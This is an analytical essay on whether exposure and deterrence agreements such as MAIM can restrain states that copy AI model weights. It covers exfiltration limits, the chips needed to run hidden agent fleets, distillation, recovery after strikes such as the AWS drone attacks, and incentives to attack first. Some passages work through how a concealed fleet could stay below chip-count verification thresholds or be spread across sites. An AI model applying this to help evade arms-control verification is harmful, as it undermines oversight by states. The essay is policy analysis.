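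Running a large model efficiently on many chips takes more work than running it at all. Nine days after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2, LMSYS, a group that develops open-source serving software, described a tuned set-up for the model on 128 GPUs in *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). The set-up uses some chips to process incoming requests and others to generate replies, and it spreads the model's 384 "experts" (sub-networks, of which only a few work on any one token) over many machines. The engineers adapted a system they had already built for an earlier model, DeepSeek R1. Experienced outsiders therefore needed roughly nine days for a model that somebody else had made. The owner's engineers, who already run the model, should need less time.

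There was hardly any delay with Kimi K3. LMSYS (2026) published its tuned set-up on 27 July, the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights. The group had also trained a small helper model that guesses the next tokens for Kimi K3 to check, so it had presumably worked with the large model beforehand. The helper raised the speed of a single output stream from about 113 to about 423 tokens a second. A poorly tuned copy still works, but its owner needs more chips to do the same amount of work.

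For demanding uses, a model's tools can matter more than the program that serves it. A model that answers questions needs few tools, but one that does AI research needs somewhere to run code, the developer's own programs and data, and chips for its experiments. The programs copy quickly, though the data may take longer to copy than the weights. Providing the chips is part of preparing the site, which is slower. An owner can send all the files at the same time, or keep copies at the second site from the start.

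Staff knowledge is the hardest part to copy, but the owner can fly engineers to the new site or have them work on it remotely. A careful owner would have them rehearse the move, after which loading the model and making it reliable might take hours or a few days. Without rehearsal, on unfamiliar chips, the same work could take weeks, which is still short compared with building a large data centre.

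### Limits on outgoing data

AI companies restrict who can send a terabyte of weights off their networks. They can limit which people and machines have access, require more than one person to approve a transfer, and cap the amount of data that leaves the network. If a cap held unapproved traffic to one megabit a second, for example, Mistral Large 4 would take 97 days to get out and the model five times larger would take well over a year, which would give the company many chances to notice.

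These measures work against thieves and dishonest employees, who have to stay within the limits or break them without being seen. The owner set the cap and can lift it for an afternoon once the right people have signed off. Jain and colleagues propose a protection that is also designed to burden outsiders rather than the owner. They describe its goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". It scrambles the way weights are laid out in a chip's memory, so an outsider who reads the memory gets disordered fragments, while the authorised program runs at nearly full speed.

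A government with legal authority over the owner can order it to lift the limits, though perhaps less quickly than the owner could. The company might challenge the order in court, and employees who objected might delay the transfer or tell the press. If the weights are on a foreign company's servers, the government may have no authority over that company. These obstacles could add days or weeks and might alert a rival. They would be smallest where the state owns the developer or already runs the project, which is likely in the kind of race that an exposure agreement is meant to restrain. A limit would bind the owner as well only if someone else held the power to lift it, which would make it more an arms-control measure than a security measure.

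A thief who steals the weights is also worse off than an owner with the same file. The thief may lack the serving program, the tools and the people who know how the model behaves, and has to work out or replace whatever is missing. Good security can therefore delay a rival's use of a stolen model by months, while the owner can still copy it in a few hours. Two states could both tighten security against theft, as RAND urges, without slowing breakout for either.

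## What a concealed copy can do and the chips it needs

A single server can run a hidden copy of a trillion-parameter model for a small team. Running tens of thousands of AI agents on it takes hundreds or thousands of chips, and training a successor at the frontier takes many more. The third premise of the copying argument, that the owner can use the copy elsewhere, therefore holds easily for small uses, but for large ones it depends on how many chips the owner has, or can quickly get, outside the exposed sites.

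### Why the weights have to fit in fast memory

Weights on a storage drive can't produce text until chips run them. For each token, the chips have to read a large part of the weights again and combine them with the text so far. Reading all of Mistral Large 4 once from the portable drive described earlier would take 17 minutes, so operators load the weights into high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in each chip and is thousands of times faster than the drive.

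A server of eight chips, each with 192 gigabytes of fast memory, holds 1,536 gigabytes. The eight-bit version of Mistral Large 4 takes up 1.05 terabytes, so it fits with about 486 gigabytes to spare. The model needs spare memory for each request's working data, mainly intermediate results for each token that the chips would otherwise have to recompute.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, calculates these quantities for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI. A request of 8,000 tokens needs about 280 megabytes of working data. If Mistral Large 4 needs the same amount per token, the server can hold about 1,700 such requests at once, or about 108 requests of 128,000 tokens, each as long as a novel. The four-bit version of the model, at 610 gigabytes, would fit on four of the chips, with room for about 35 of the long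 requests.

One loaded copy can handle many requests together because each time the chips read through the weights, they can work out the next token for one request or for several hundred. Serving only one person therefore wastes most of what the server can do. The chips that Epoch AI describes can in theory each read eight terabytes a second, so eight of them could read all the weights of Mistral Large 4 in 16 milliseconds. Epoch AI fitted its calculations to test results and found that real systems reached about 30 per cent of the theoretical memory speed, so each pass would take 55 milliseconds.

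An agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps, using tools such as a programming environment. Hundreds of agents can share one running instance of a model, so the number of instances is a poor guide to how much work the model is doing.

### Chips and power for one, 1,000 and 30,000 agents

To estimate how many tokens a given number of chips can produce, Epoch AI splits each request into two stages. The chips first read the whole input, at a speed limited mainly by how fast they can do arithmetic. They then write the output one token at a time, at a speed limited mainly by how fast they can read memory. Because the two stages strain different parts of the chip, the chips can read one batch of requests while writing the answers to another. A helper model like the one LMSYS trained for Kimi K3 speeds up the writing further.

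This theory gave an estimate of about 640,000 output tokens a second for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips handling requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Calibrating the model against 111 real test runs lowered the estimate to 400,000. Epoch AI then applied the method to all 48,000 racks of GB200 and newer GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. Dividing its worldwide totals by the number of racks gives averages of about 417,000 output tokens a second per rack for short requests, 125,000 for requests with 25,000 tokens of input, and 10,400 for those with 128,000. Epoch AI considers 25,000 tokens of input typical of agents that write code, though long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

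The table below uses these averages to estimate the chips and power needed. Each agent writes 35 tokens a second without a break, the minimum speed Epoch AI assumes users will accept. In the shared columns, agents share a model like Kimi K2.6 with four-bit weights, and chips are counted in whole racks, except that a lone agent gets one eight-chip server. In the column for separate copies, each agent runs Mistral Large 4 at eight bits on its own eight-chip server. Power is assumed to be two kilowatts per chip, a round figure meant to cover the chip's share of the server, network and cooling. The chip counts include no spares for breakdowns.

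| Agents working at once | A separate copy for each | Shared copies, 25,000-token inputs | Shared copies, 128,000-token inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 chips, 16 kW | 8 chips, 16 kW | 8 chips, 16 kW |
| 1,000 | 8,000 chips, 16 MW | 72 chips, 144 kW | 288 chips, 576 kW |
| 30,000 | 240,000 chips, 480 MW | 648 chips, 1.3 MW | 7,272 chips, 14.5 MW |

If each running instance had its own chips, 30,000 of them would fill one of the world's largest data centres. In practice, an owner would have instances share chips, which reduces the number needed by a factor of 33 to 370. The largest fleet a concealed site could run varies elevenfold with the length of the inputs, so anyone who estimates its size should also say what the agents are doing.

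The figures in the shared columns could be too high, because agents often stop writing while they wait for a program to finish. Epoch AI also treats every request as new, while a real agent can reuse most of its working data from one step to the next. But the best closed models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI places Kimi K2.6 close to the level GPT-5 reached in August 2025 and guesses that it is much smaller than GPT-5.5. If a frontier model needed five times as many chips to produce the same number of tokens, 30,000 agents with long inputs would need about 36,000 chips and 73 megawatts. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives 350 megawatts for the original Colossus data centre in Memphis, which xAI built to train its models.

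### What each scale of use is good for

A planning staff needs few chips. According to Epoch AI, recent reports say that Apple lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Two hundred planners each using that many in an eight-hour day would need 174,000 tokens a second, which two racks could supply if the inputs were of medium length. Employees at Meta averaged about one million output tokens a day. At that rate, a single eight-chip server could probably serve all two hundred planners.

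A cyber operation could also be small, because a few capable agents may be enough to attack a few targets. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that the company's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, the upper end of what METR's tests can measure. The hours are the time a skilled person would need, and the model has to succeed only half the time. The test tasks also have no defender who notices the intrusion and responds. Still, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that autonomous agents were behind several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026. If a few such agents could disable a power grid or steal a rival's weights, a single hidden server would matter a great deal, and no exposure agreement would prevent the owner from having one.

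Automated AI research takes a larger fleet of agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. The figure comes from Anthropic's post on how it measures its own use of AI, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Based on the table, a model like Kimi K2.6 could generate the text for that many agents on somewhere between 650 and 7,300 chips. Anthropic's own fleet may well use more, since its best models are probably larger.

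Those agents still worked with people. Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy. A state that copied the weights and the agents' software to a hidden site would still need many of the people who direct the agents.

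A hidden laboratory would also need chips for experiments. AI researchers test an idea by training models with and without it, which can take far more computing than writing the code. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, cites an estimate that OpenAI used 44 per cent of its computing for inference in 2025, which left about half for training and experiments. The company had roughly 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year, according to Josh You of Epoch AI. A hidden laboratory with a few thousand chips could run as many agents as Anthropic does, but the agents would have to wait for chips to run their experiments or choose much smaller ones.

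Economy-wide use would need far more chips. Epoch AI calculates that if all the software engineers in the world who use AI every day used it as heavily as those at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With medium-length inputs, that would take between 115,000 and 2.3 million chips for this one profession. A state could not easily conceal such use, and it would have little reason to, because the benefit comes from millions of people having access.

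### Whether a shortage of chips would delay breakout

Defenders of exposure agreements can argue that even if copying the weights takes hours, breakout would take longer, because a protected site for tens of thousands of agents could take months to prepare. Buying the chips could also expose the owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that governments track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centres, because AI chips pass through a narrow supply chain.

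This argument is sound for a state that starts with nothing outside its exposed sites, but weaker for one that already owns many chips, because a concealed fleet could be a very small part of its stock. The 7,272 chips in the table are about 0.2 per cent of the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. Even the 36,000 chips needed for a model five times as demanding are only about 1 per cent. Supply is also growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 Google-designed AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, and that the computing power added worldwide is doubling every nine months. A rival would need good records of where the other chips were to notice that a few thousand were missing.

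A state can also spread its chips across several sites. A rack producing 125,000 output tokens a second from medium-length inputs takes in and sends out about 3.3 million tokens a second. At four bytes of text per token, that is about 100 megabits a second, which an ordinary business connection can carry. The chips that share one loaded copy of the model need fast links to each other, but separate copies hardly need to communicate. The nine racks that serve 30,000 agents could therefore be in nine different buildings.

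Scher and Thiergart use the same asymmetry for verification. They suggest grouping chips in sets of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text that goes in and out during inference, but not the weight updates that chips exchange during training. An inspector could then be fairly sure, without seeing any of a data centre's software, that it was not taking part in a large training run. These limits would not stop inference with a copied model, because they are designed to allow inference.

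The chips may already be in use in data centres that belong to somebody else. Cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. These data centres are not hidden, so a copy running in one is safe only while the rival does not know which one it is in or does not dare to attack it. The model's owner also needs the cloud company's cooperation and loses income from every chip it takes away from customers. But the copy needs no new chips or buildings, so the delay could shrink from months to days.

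*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so that smaller activities stay private. The 30,000 agents with long inputs would be covered. With medium-length inputs, they would need 648 chips and would not be covered, although they might still be doing research that a rival would find alarming. Any threshold based on the number of chips will have this problem, because better software and smaller models keep reducing the number needed for the same work.

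The need for chips would therefore delay research that requires large experiments, but the delay may be very short for work that is mostly reading, reasoning and writing code. A rival would get months of warning about a hidden laboratory on the scale of OpenAI's, but could get far less about a few thousand agents planning a campaign or searching for flaws in software.

### How using a copy can turn into improving it

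Using a model and training one are less separate than the copying argument implies, because the same chips can do both and an owner can improve a finished model with far less computing than it took to create it.

Post-training is the simplest way. Suppose the owner of the earlier example model, which uses 100 billion weights per token and took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, wants to specialise it in military logistics using 10 billion tokens of documents and worked examples. By the same rule of thumb, this takes 6 × 10²¹ operations, a thousandth of the original run. A rack of 72 GB200 chips has a rated maximum of 720 quadrillion four-bit operations a second. If eight-bit operations run half as fast and training achieves 30 per cent of the maximum, the rack sustains about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and two racks finish in around eight hours.

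This example uses two racks because training the whole model takes more memory than one rack has. During training the chips store a correction for every weight and running averages that keep the corrections steady, and a common method takes about 16 bytes per weight in all. For a model with 1.05 trillion weights that is almost 17 terabytes, while one rack of GB200 chips has 13.4. Engineers can avoid most of this extra memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, which is less thorough but needs little more memory than inference.

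Reinforcement learning narrows the gap between use and training further, because most of the work is attempting problems, which is inference. In INTELLECT-2, the run that relied on volunteers, the inference side had more than 800 machines or groups of machines and used four times as much computing as the side that adjusted the weights. An inspector who saw only the volunteers' machines would have seen a model answering questions. Slow connections did little harm, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), because the volunteers' machines could work with a version of the model a few updates old and so kept generating attempts while the new weights were on their way.

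How much an owner could gain this way is uncertain, but the recent history of OpenAI's models suggests it could be a lot. OpenAI has published a measure of how well its models predict text after pre-training, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though they are nearly three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to models that reason at length before they answer. However, the measure rests on a small sample of text, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph of the scores is an artefact. Pre-training has also improved markedly since GPT-5.3.

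Even if Mowshowitz is right, a small hidden site could not expect the same gains from post-training as OpenAI, which had the resources of a very large company. But an agreement that covered only pre-training would have missed most of what made those models better.

Distillation transfers a large model's abilities to a smaller one by training the smaller model to imitate the large model's answers to many questions. At the rate for short requests, one rack could generate 36 billion tokens a day, so 100 billion tokens would take under three days. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on those tokens takes 4.8 × 10²¹ operations, which the same rack could do in about half a day. The small model would be weaker than the large one, particularly on problems unlike those it was trained on. But it would fit easily on a single chip, and a concealed site could run far more instances of it.

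Distillation can also spread abilities without anyone copying the weights, since whoever trains the smaller model needs only the larger one's answers. If a state lets an ally's engineers query its model freely, the ally may end up with one that does many of the same things. A rule that restricted only the transfer of weights would not cover this.

### Automated research as a route back to development

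The largest gains could come from having the copy do AI research. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so discovering them could make up for some of the chips a hidden site lacks.

The fullest outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose main results are given in the Indian Express. Scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training computing had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping the company's researchers. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, but this figure comes from informal polls and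 interviews, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without AI.

METR found that the growth in Anthropic's training computing did not speed up, but the company could still have added large amounts of computing throughout the year at its usual pace. The finding therefore doesn't show that a hidden copy could keep improving without more chips. Anthropic's researchers also had a frontier developer's resources for testing ideas. The result shows that AI can make a well-equipped laboratory faster, but not how much it would help a poorly equipped one.

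Outsiders also cannot work out which discoveries mattered most. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

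AI systems have improved quickly at the routine parts of research. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. In 2024 AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and fifteen months later they scored close to the maximum. Rerunning someone else's experiment is very different from choosing a good one, but a small concealed staff would be glad to hand such routine work to a model.

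### What still needs a large site

Pre-training a new frontier model is still the hardest thing to do in secret. In 2025 Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more, which would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. On the same assumptions as before, the 101 racks that serve 30,000 agents with long inputs would take almost three years to finish such a run. The Microsoft data centre near Atlanta, Epoch AI's example of a frontier site, could do it in 39 days.

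The same 101 racks could, however, complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations in about three weeks. That is roughly the scale of GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and with today's better algorithms it would produce a more capable model. So a concealed site built for large-scale inference could also do training that would have been near the frontier a few years ago.

An owner might try to avoid needing one large site by spreading a training run over many. This is hard because the chips normally have to update each other several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Epoch AI calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model over ordinary home internet connections would take 5,000 years if the machines exchanged every update in full.

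Newer methods reduce the traffic between sites. With one called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes, which cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of up to 500. Developers can also send the changes at lower precision or send only the largest ones. But training at eight sites instead of one lowers performance as much as cutting the training computing by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI's rough extrapolation to 10,000 sites raises that factor to six.

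*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that link several of their own data centres and volunteers who pool their computers over the internet. Epoch AI has sketched a training run that such companies could carry out, drawing ten gigawatts from about a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Each site would still be enormous, so spreading the run out this way gives an attacker more targets but does not hide them.

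The volunteer projects are harder to see and much smaller. At the end of 2025, their largest training runs had taken about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest frontier models, and the biggest active network was about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The projects' scale had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, the volunteers would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, because they would have to gather so many chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed only about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days at its peak.

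A state with several hidden clusters could connect them with better lines than volunteers have, and it would not have to persuade strangers to take part. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of as few as 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run. With GB200 chips, a run of 10²⁷ operations in a hundred days would take about 16 such groups if splitting the work between sites did not slow it down. With the eight-site penalty, it would take 24 groups, or 120,000 chips, and the real penalty for 24 sites would be higher. Assuming two kilowatts a chip, each site would draw ten megawatts.

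## What an attack on an exposed site would still destroy

A missile strike on a training site destroys chips, buildings and power equipment, and can delay the owner's next model by months or years. A finished model survives if the owner has also stored its weights elsewhere. The copying argument's first premise, that exposure lets a rival destroy what matters, is therefore true of chips and future models but not of those copied weights.

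### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

The closest real case involved ordinary cloud computing. On 1 March 2026, objects hit an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire, according to an AWS notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks at the time. AWS soon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the UAE and that a nearby drone strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had chosen the Bahrain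 site because AWS ran US military work there. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

AWS builds each region from several "availability zones", which are separate data centres with their own power, cooling and networks. A region can keep working after losing one zone, but the attack disabled two of the three in the UAE at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that customers' usual recovery plans failed because they relied on the zones backing one another up. Customers were responsible for keeping any copies outside the region.

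Customers who could restart elsewhere did so quickly. The ride-hailing company Careem moved to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). EnterpriseAM, a business news publisher, restored its website by moving it to another region and recovering the missing data by hand from its local systems. On the same morning, a large Abu Dhabi bank's app was still down. Kong, whose software manages traffic between programs, had a read-only version of its service running about 29 hours after the first strike, according to its incident log, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Its engineers had tried to move the service to Bahrain but found that critical AWS services there were not responding.

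Customers had a few weeks to move their data out of Bahrain. *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a log kept by the database company MongoDB, records that on 2 March databases and backups there were expected to keep working. By 26 March customers could no longer modify their databases, and by 1 April they could not run them, move them or restore them from backups. In September AWS told customers that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that most customers had by then resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies. AWS still had no date for reopening the damaged sites.

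Six months after the strikes, data with a distant copy had long been back in use, but the rest was lost and the buildings were still out of service. An AI developer could protect its data more easily than these companies, because finished weights are a single set of files that no longer changes, while a bank's records change every second. Replacing the computing capacity would be much harder. Careem moved into capacity that AWS already had elsewhere, but nobody keeps 100,000 idle AI chips ready for a developer that has lost its own. The strikes also made hardening more attractive, and the UAE is now considering underground data centres, which an exposure agreement would forbid for large AI sites.

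### A training run struck on day 60

Suppose a developer plans a 90-day training run, sends a checkpoint to another site every day, and loses the whole cluster on day 60. It loses at most one day of computation. But the run still needs 30 days' work, which takes 300 days on a reserve cluster a tenth the size. The model is finished around day 360 instead of day 90, or up to ten days later if the developer has to repeat a full day's work. In general,

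time to finish after the attack = days of work left ÷ share of the original computing that survives

The table applies this to attacks on different days, assuming that the reserve cluster is ready at once.

| Day of the attack | Work left | Reserve half the size | Reserve a tenth the size | Reserve a hundredth the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 days | 120 days | 600 days | 16 years |
| 60 | 30 days | 60 days | 300 days | 8 years |
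| 85 | 5 days | 10 days | 50 days | 500 days |

Nearly all the delay comes from the loss of chips. Wildeford and Delaney object to MAIM partly because a developer could move its training to another facility or rebuild the one it lost. If the developer has a second site half the size of the first, an attack on day 60 delays the model by only a month. A rival that wanted a longer delay would have to hit both sites, and *Superintelligence Strategy* puts large-scale attacks on many data centres at the top of its escalation ladder. Rebuilding is slow, especially if the owner wants the new site to survive another attack. The same paper estimates that building underground takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and raises the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

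Keeping the checkpoints off site is easy. A finished model needs one or two bytes per weight. To resume training, a developer needs a checkpoint that stores each weight at higher precision, commonly four bytes, along with two running averages of its recent corrections, at four bytes each. For a model the size of Mistral Large 4, with 1.05 trillion weights, the checkpoint is 12.6 terabytes, twelve times the size of the eight-bit finished version. Sending it takes 2 hours 48 minutes at ten gigabits a second and 17 minutes at a hundred. A checkpoint for a model five times larger takes 14 hours at ten gigabits a second, so the developer could still send one every day. At one gigabit a second, even the smaller checkpoint takes 28 hours, so the developer would have to send one every other day and could lose two days' work. The developer also needs the training data and programs at the second site,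 but it can copy them beforehand because they change little during a run.

The developer may not need to finish the run. Towards the end of training, developers usually make smaller and smaller corrections to the weights, which lets them settle and improves the model. A developer who lost its cluster on day 60 could go straight to this last phase. If the phase needed the equivalent of five days on the original cluster, it would take 50 days on the reserve. The developer would then have a model on day 110, only 20 days late, trained with 72 per cent of the planned computing. It would be weaker than planned, but perhaps not by much, since performance usually rises slowly with computing. A rival that attacks late in a run therefore can't be sure of preventing a dangerous model, even if it destroys every chip at the site.

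Covert sabotage can waste more computation than a missile, because every checkpoint sent off site after the tampering begins contains the damage. If the tampering starts on day 20 and the developer discovers it on day 60, the last sound copy is 40 days old. Abecassis is right that a sabotaged developer can return to its last good version, but only if it kept that version and can identify it. Because its chips are intact, it can then repeat the 40 days at full speed and finish on day 130.

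### How long a surviving model stays valuable

A stored model doesn't get worse, but its advantage over other models shrinks as their developers keep training. Epoch AI found that the computing used for frontier training grows about fivefold a year, and the lowest estimate Barnett collected is that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. Multiplied together, these rates give a factor of about fifteen a year. If the growth comes from faster clusters rather than longer runs, a frontier developer could match a model that took 90 days to train in about six days a year later, and in under ten hours after two years.

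If a state had hidden a copy of GPT-5 as a strategic reserve in August 2025, its rivals could have downloaded a similar model, Kimi K2.6, for free within about a year. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. With that gap, a model that its owner can't replace would lose its lead over the rival's best model in about six months.

How much a copy's age matters depends on its use. An old model can plan supply routes as well as it ever did, but in cyber operations it would face defenders with newer models, who may already have fixed the flaws it can find. The owner can also improve the copy through post-training, so that it falls behind newer models more slowly.

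The decline is also slower if an agreement stops training everywhere. Suppose two states halt large runs when one of them is six months ahead. Its best model stays the best for as long as the halt lasts, unless smaller runs catch up. If the agreement allowed runs with up to a hundredth of the computing used for the last frontier model, and efficiency tripled each year, others could match that model after about four years. At sixtyfold a year, the highest of Barnett's estimates, they would need just over one year, though efficiency would probably improve more slowly if nobody could test ideas at full scale. A model finished just before an agreement is worth more if the agreement restrains training well. Each state therefore has a reason to rush one more model to completion before signing, and the state that is behind has a reason not to sign.

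An attack on only one side has the opposite effect. Suppose state A is 180 days ahead of state B when B destroys A's cluster on day 60 of the run described above. If A's reserve is a tenth the size of that cluster, its next model arrives 270 days late. If B keeps training at its usual pace, A falls from six months ahead to three months behind, even though it lost no weights. In this case exposure does restrain A, and fairly quickly.

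But A may retaliate. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, the unnamed defender of MAIM sees no general reason why sabotaging a rival's project would stop the rival from sabotaging yours. If both sides lose nine-tenths of their chips, B needs almost five years to do the work it could have done in six months, unless it rebuilds or finds better methods. During that time, A's surviving model stays ahead. An exchange of attacks therefore works much like an agreement to stop training, because it preserves the lead of whichever side had the better model when the attacks began.

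### What surviving copies do to the incentive to attack

Surviving copies of the weights make an attack less useful. If two states are evenly matched, this is reassuring because each gains less by attacking first. But if one state already has a model that gives it a decisive advantage, the other loses its best means of pressure.

An example with invented numbers shows both effects. States A and B each have an existing model worth 4 points and a site worth 3 points where they are building the next one. A state's score is its own points minus its rival's. Any attack also lowers both scores by 5 points to account for damage, sanctions and the risk of a wider war. An attack always destroys the site, but it destroys the existing model only if the owner has no copy elsewhere. Scores are given with A's first.

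| What the states do | No copies elsewhere | Both have copies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A attacks, B waits | 2, −12 | −2, −8 |
| A waits, B attacks | −12, 2 | −8, −2 |
| Both attack | −5, −5 | −5, −5 |

Without copies, A does better by attacking whatever B does. It scores 2 instead of 0 if B waits, and −5 instead of −12 if B attacks. B is in the same position, so both attack and end with −5, although both would have preferred to wait. With copies, attacking a state that waits scores −2, so neither wants to begin. A would still rather attack than be the only one attacked, which means that peace depends on what each expects of the other. If G is what an attack takes from the rival, C is what it costs, and p is the chance that the rival is about to attack, then attacking pays when

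p > 1 − G ÷ C

Copies reduce G from 7 to 3. With C at 5, A then waits unless it thinks B is more than 40 per cent likely to attack. Without copies, A attacks even if it is sure that B is peaceful.

Now suppose A's existing model is worth 20 points, while B's is still worth 4. If B does nothing, it scores −16. If A has no copy elsewhere, B can raise its score to 2 by attacking, so A has good reason to take B's threats seriously and negotiate. If A does have a copy, an attack lowers B's score to −18. A knows this, so it can ignore the threat.

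Both results assume that the copy is as useful as the original. If A has few chips outside its exposed sites, the copy may be worth only a quarter as much until A gets more. A's decisive model would then be worth 5 points after an attack, B would score −3 by attacking and −16 by waiting, and B's threat to attack would work again. Between the evenly matched states, the surviving models would be worth 1 point each, G would rise to 6, and both states would again prefer to attack. A backup therefore does less to calm a rivalry or free a leader from pressure when its owner has few protected chips to run it on.

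In all these cases, each side wants to copy early. If only A has a copy in the evenly matched example, A does better to attack, whatever B does, and B's best response is to attack as well. A ends with −1 and B with −9, compared with −5 each if neither had a copy. B would therefore hurry to make its own. Unusually for an arms race, both states are better off once both have finished, because they can then settle on waiting. A state that doesn't want to attack might want its rival to know that it has a backup, but not where, so that the rival has less reason to strike.

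A leading developer with a decisive model wants to copy it elsewhere as soon as possible, and its rival may be tempted to attack before the copying is complete. If the developer waited until the model was finished to start copying, the next few hours would be very dangerous. A careful developer sends checkpoints away throughout the run, so the rival never gets that opportunity. The rival has to attack when it knows least about what the model will be able to do, while the model is still too weak to be decisive.

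### The cost of waiting for better intelligence

If a 90-day training run has to finish on a reserve cluster a tenth the size, each remaining day of work takes ten days, so the attack delays the model by nine days for each day that was left. A rival that attacks on day 60 therefore gains 270 days. If it waits until day 80 to learn more about the model, it gains 90 days, and if it waits until day 89, it gains only nine. An attack after day 90 can't prevent the model from existing.

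This makes a known weakness of MAIM worse. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states can't see one another's progress well enough to know when to intervene. They can count chips and data centres, but advances in algorithms, model designs and the efficient use of data may matter as much. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, whose low cost surprised senior American officials in two administrations. A state may miss a breakthrough and be dominated by its rival, or it may see one where there is none and attack, for instance when the rival has been stockpiling chips for a national cloud service.

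Arnold also describes how fear of being attacked can become a reason to attack. Each government expects the other to strike a rival it believes is close to superintelligence, so each concludes that it should strike first. In the example above, both governments' estimates of p rise together until they pass the threshold. Surviving copies help by raising the threshold, since a state that expects to keep its model would lose less if it were hit first. They do not help when a state believes its rival is about to finish a decisive training run, because it has to act before the run ends or lose the chance.

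Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead to attacks by mistake. They reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, which at least proposes inspections and agreed steps of escalation. This is a fair defence of inspections, since inspectors at an exposed site could report how far a training run has progressed and roughly how much computing it has used. But a rival would lose time waiting for their report, and an attack after the run is over would come too late.

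### Critics of MAIM and its authors' replies

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its AI development bears "essentially the same costs" as one that suffers an attack. Each loses its programme, so a state might as well carry on and hope to avoid an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute a similar view to Abecassis, who thinks an attack would not harm a determined rival enough to stop it from racing.

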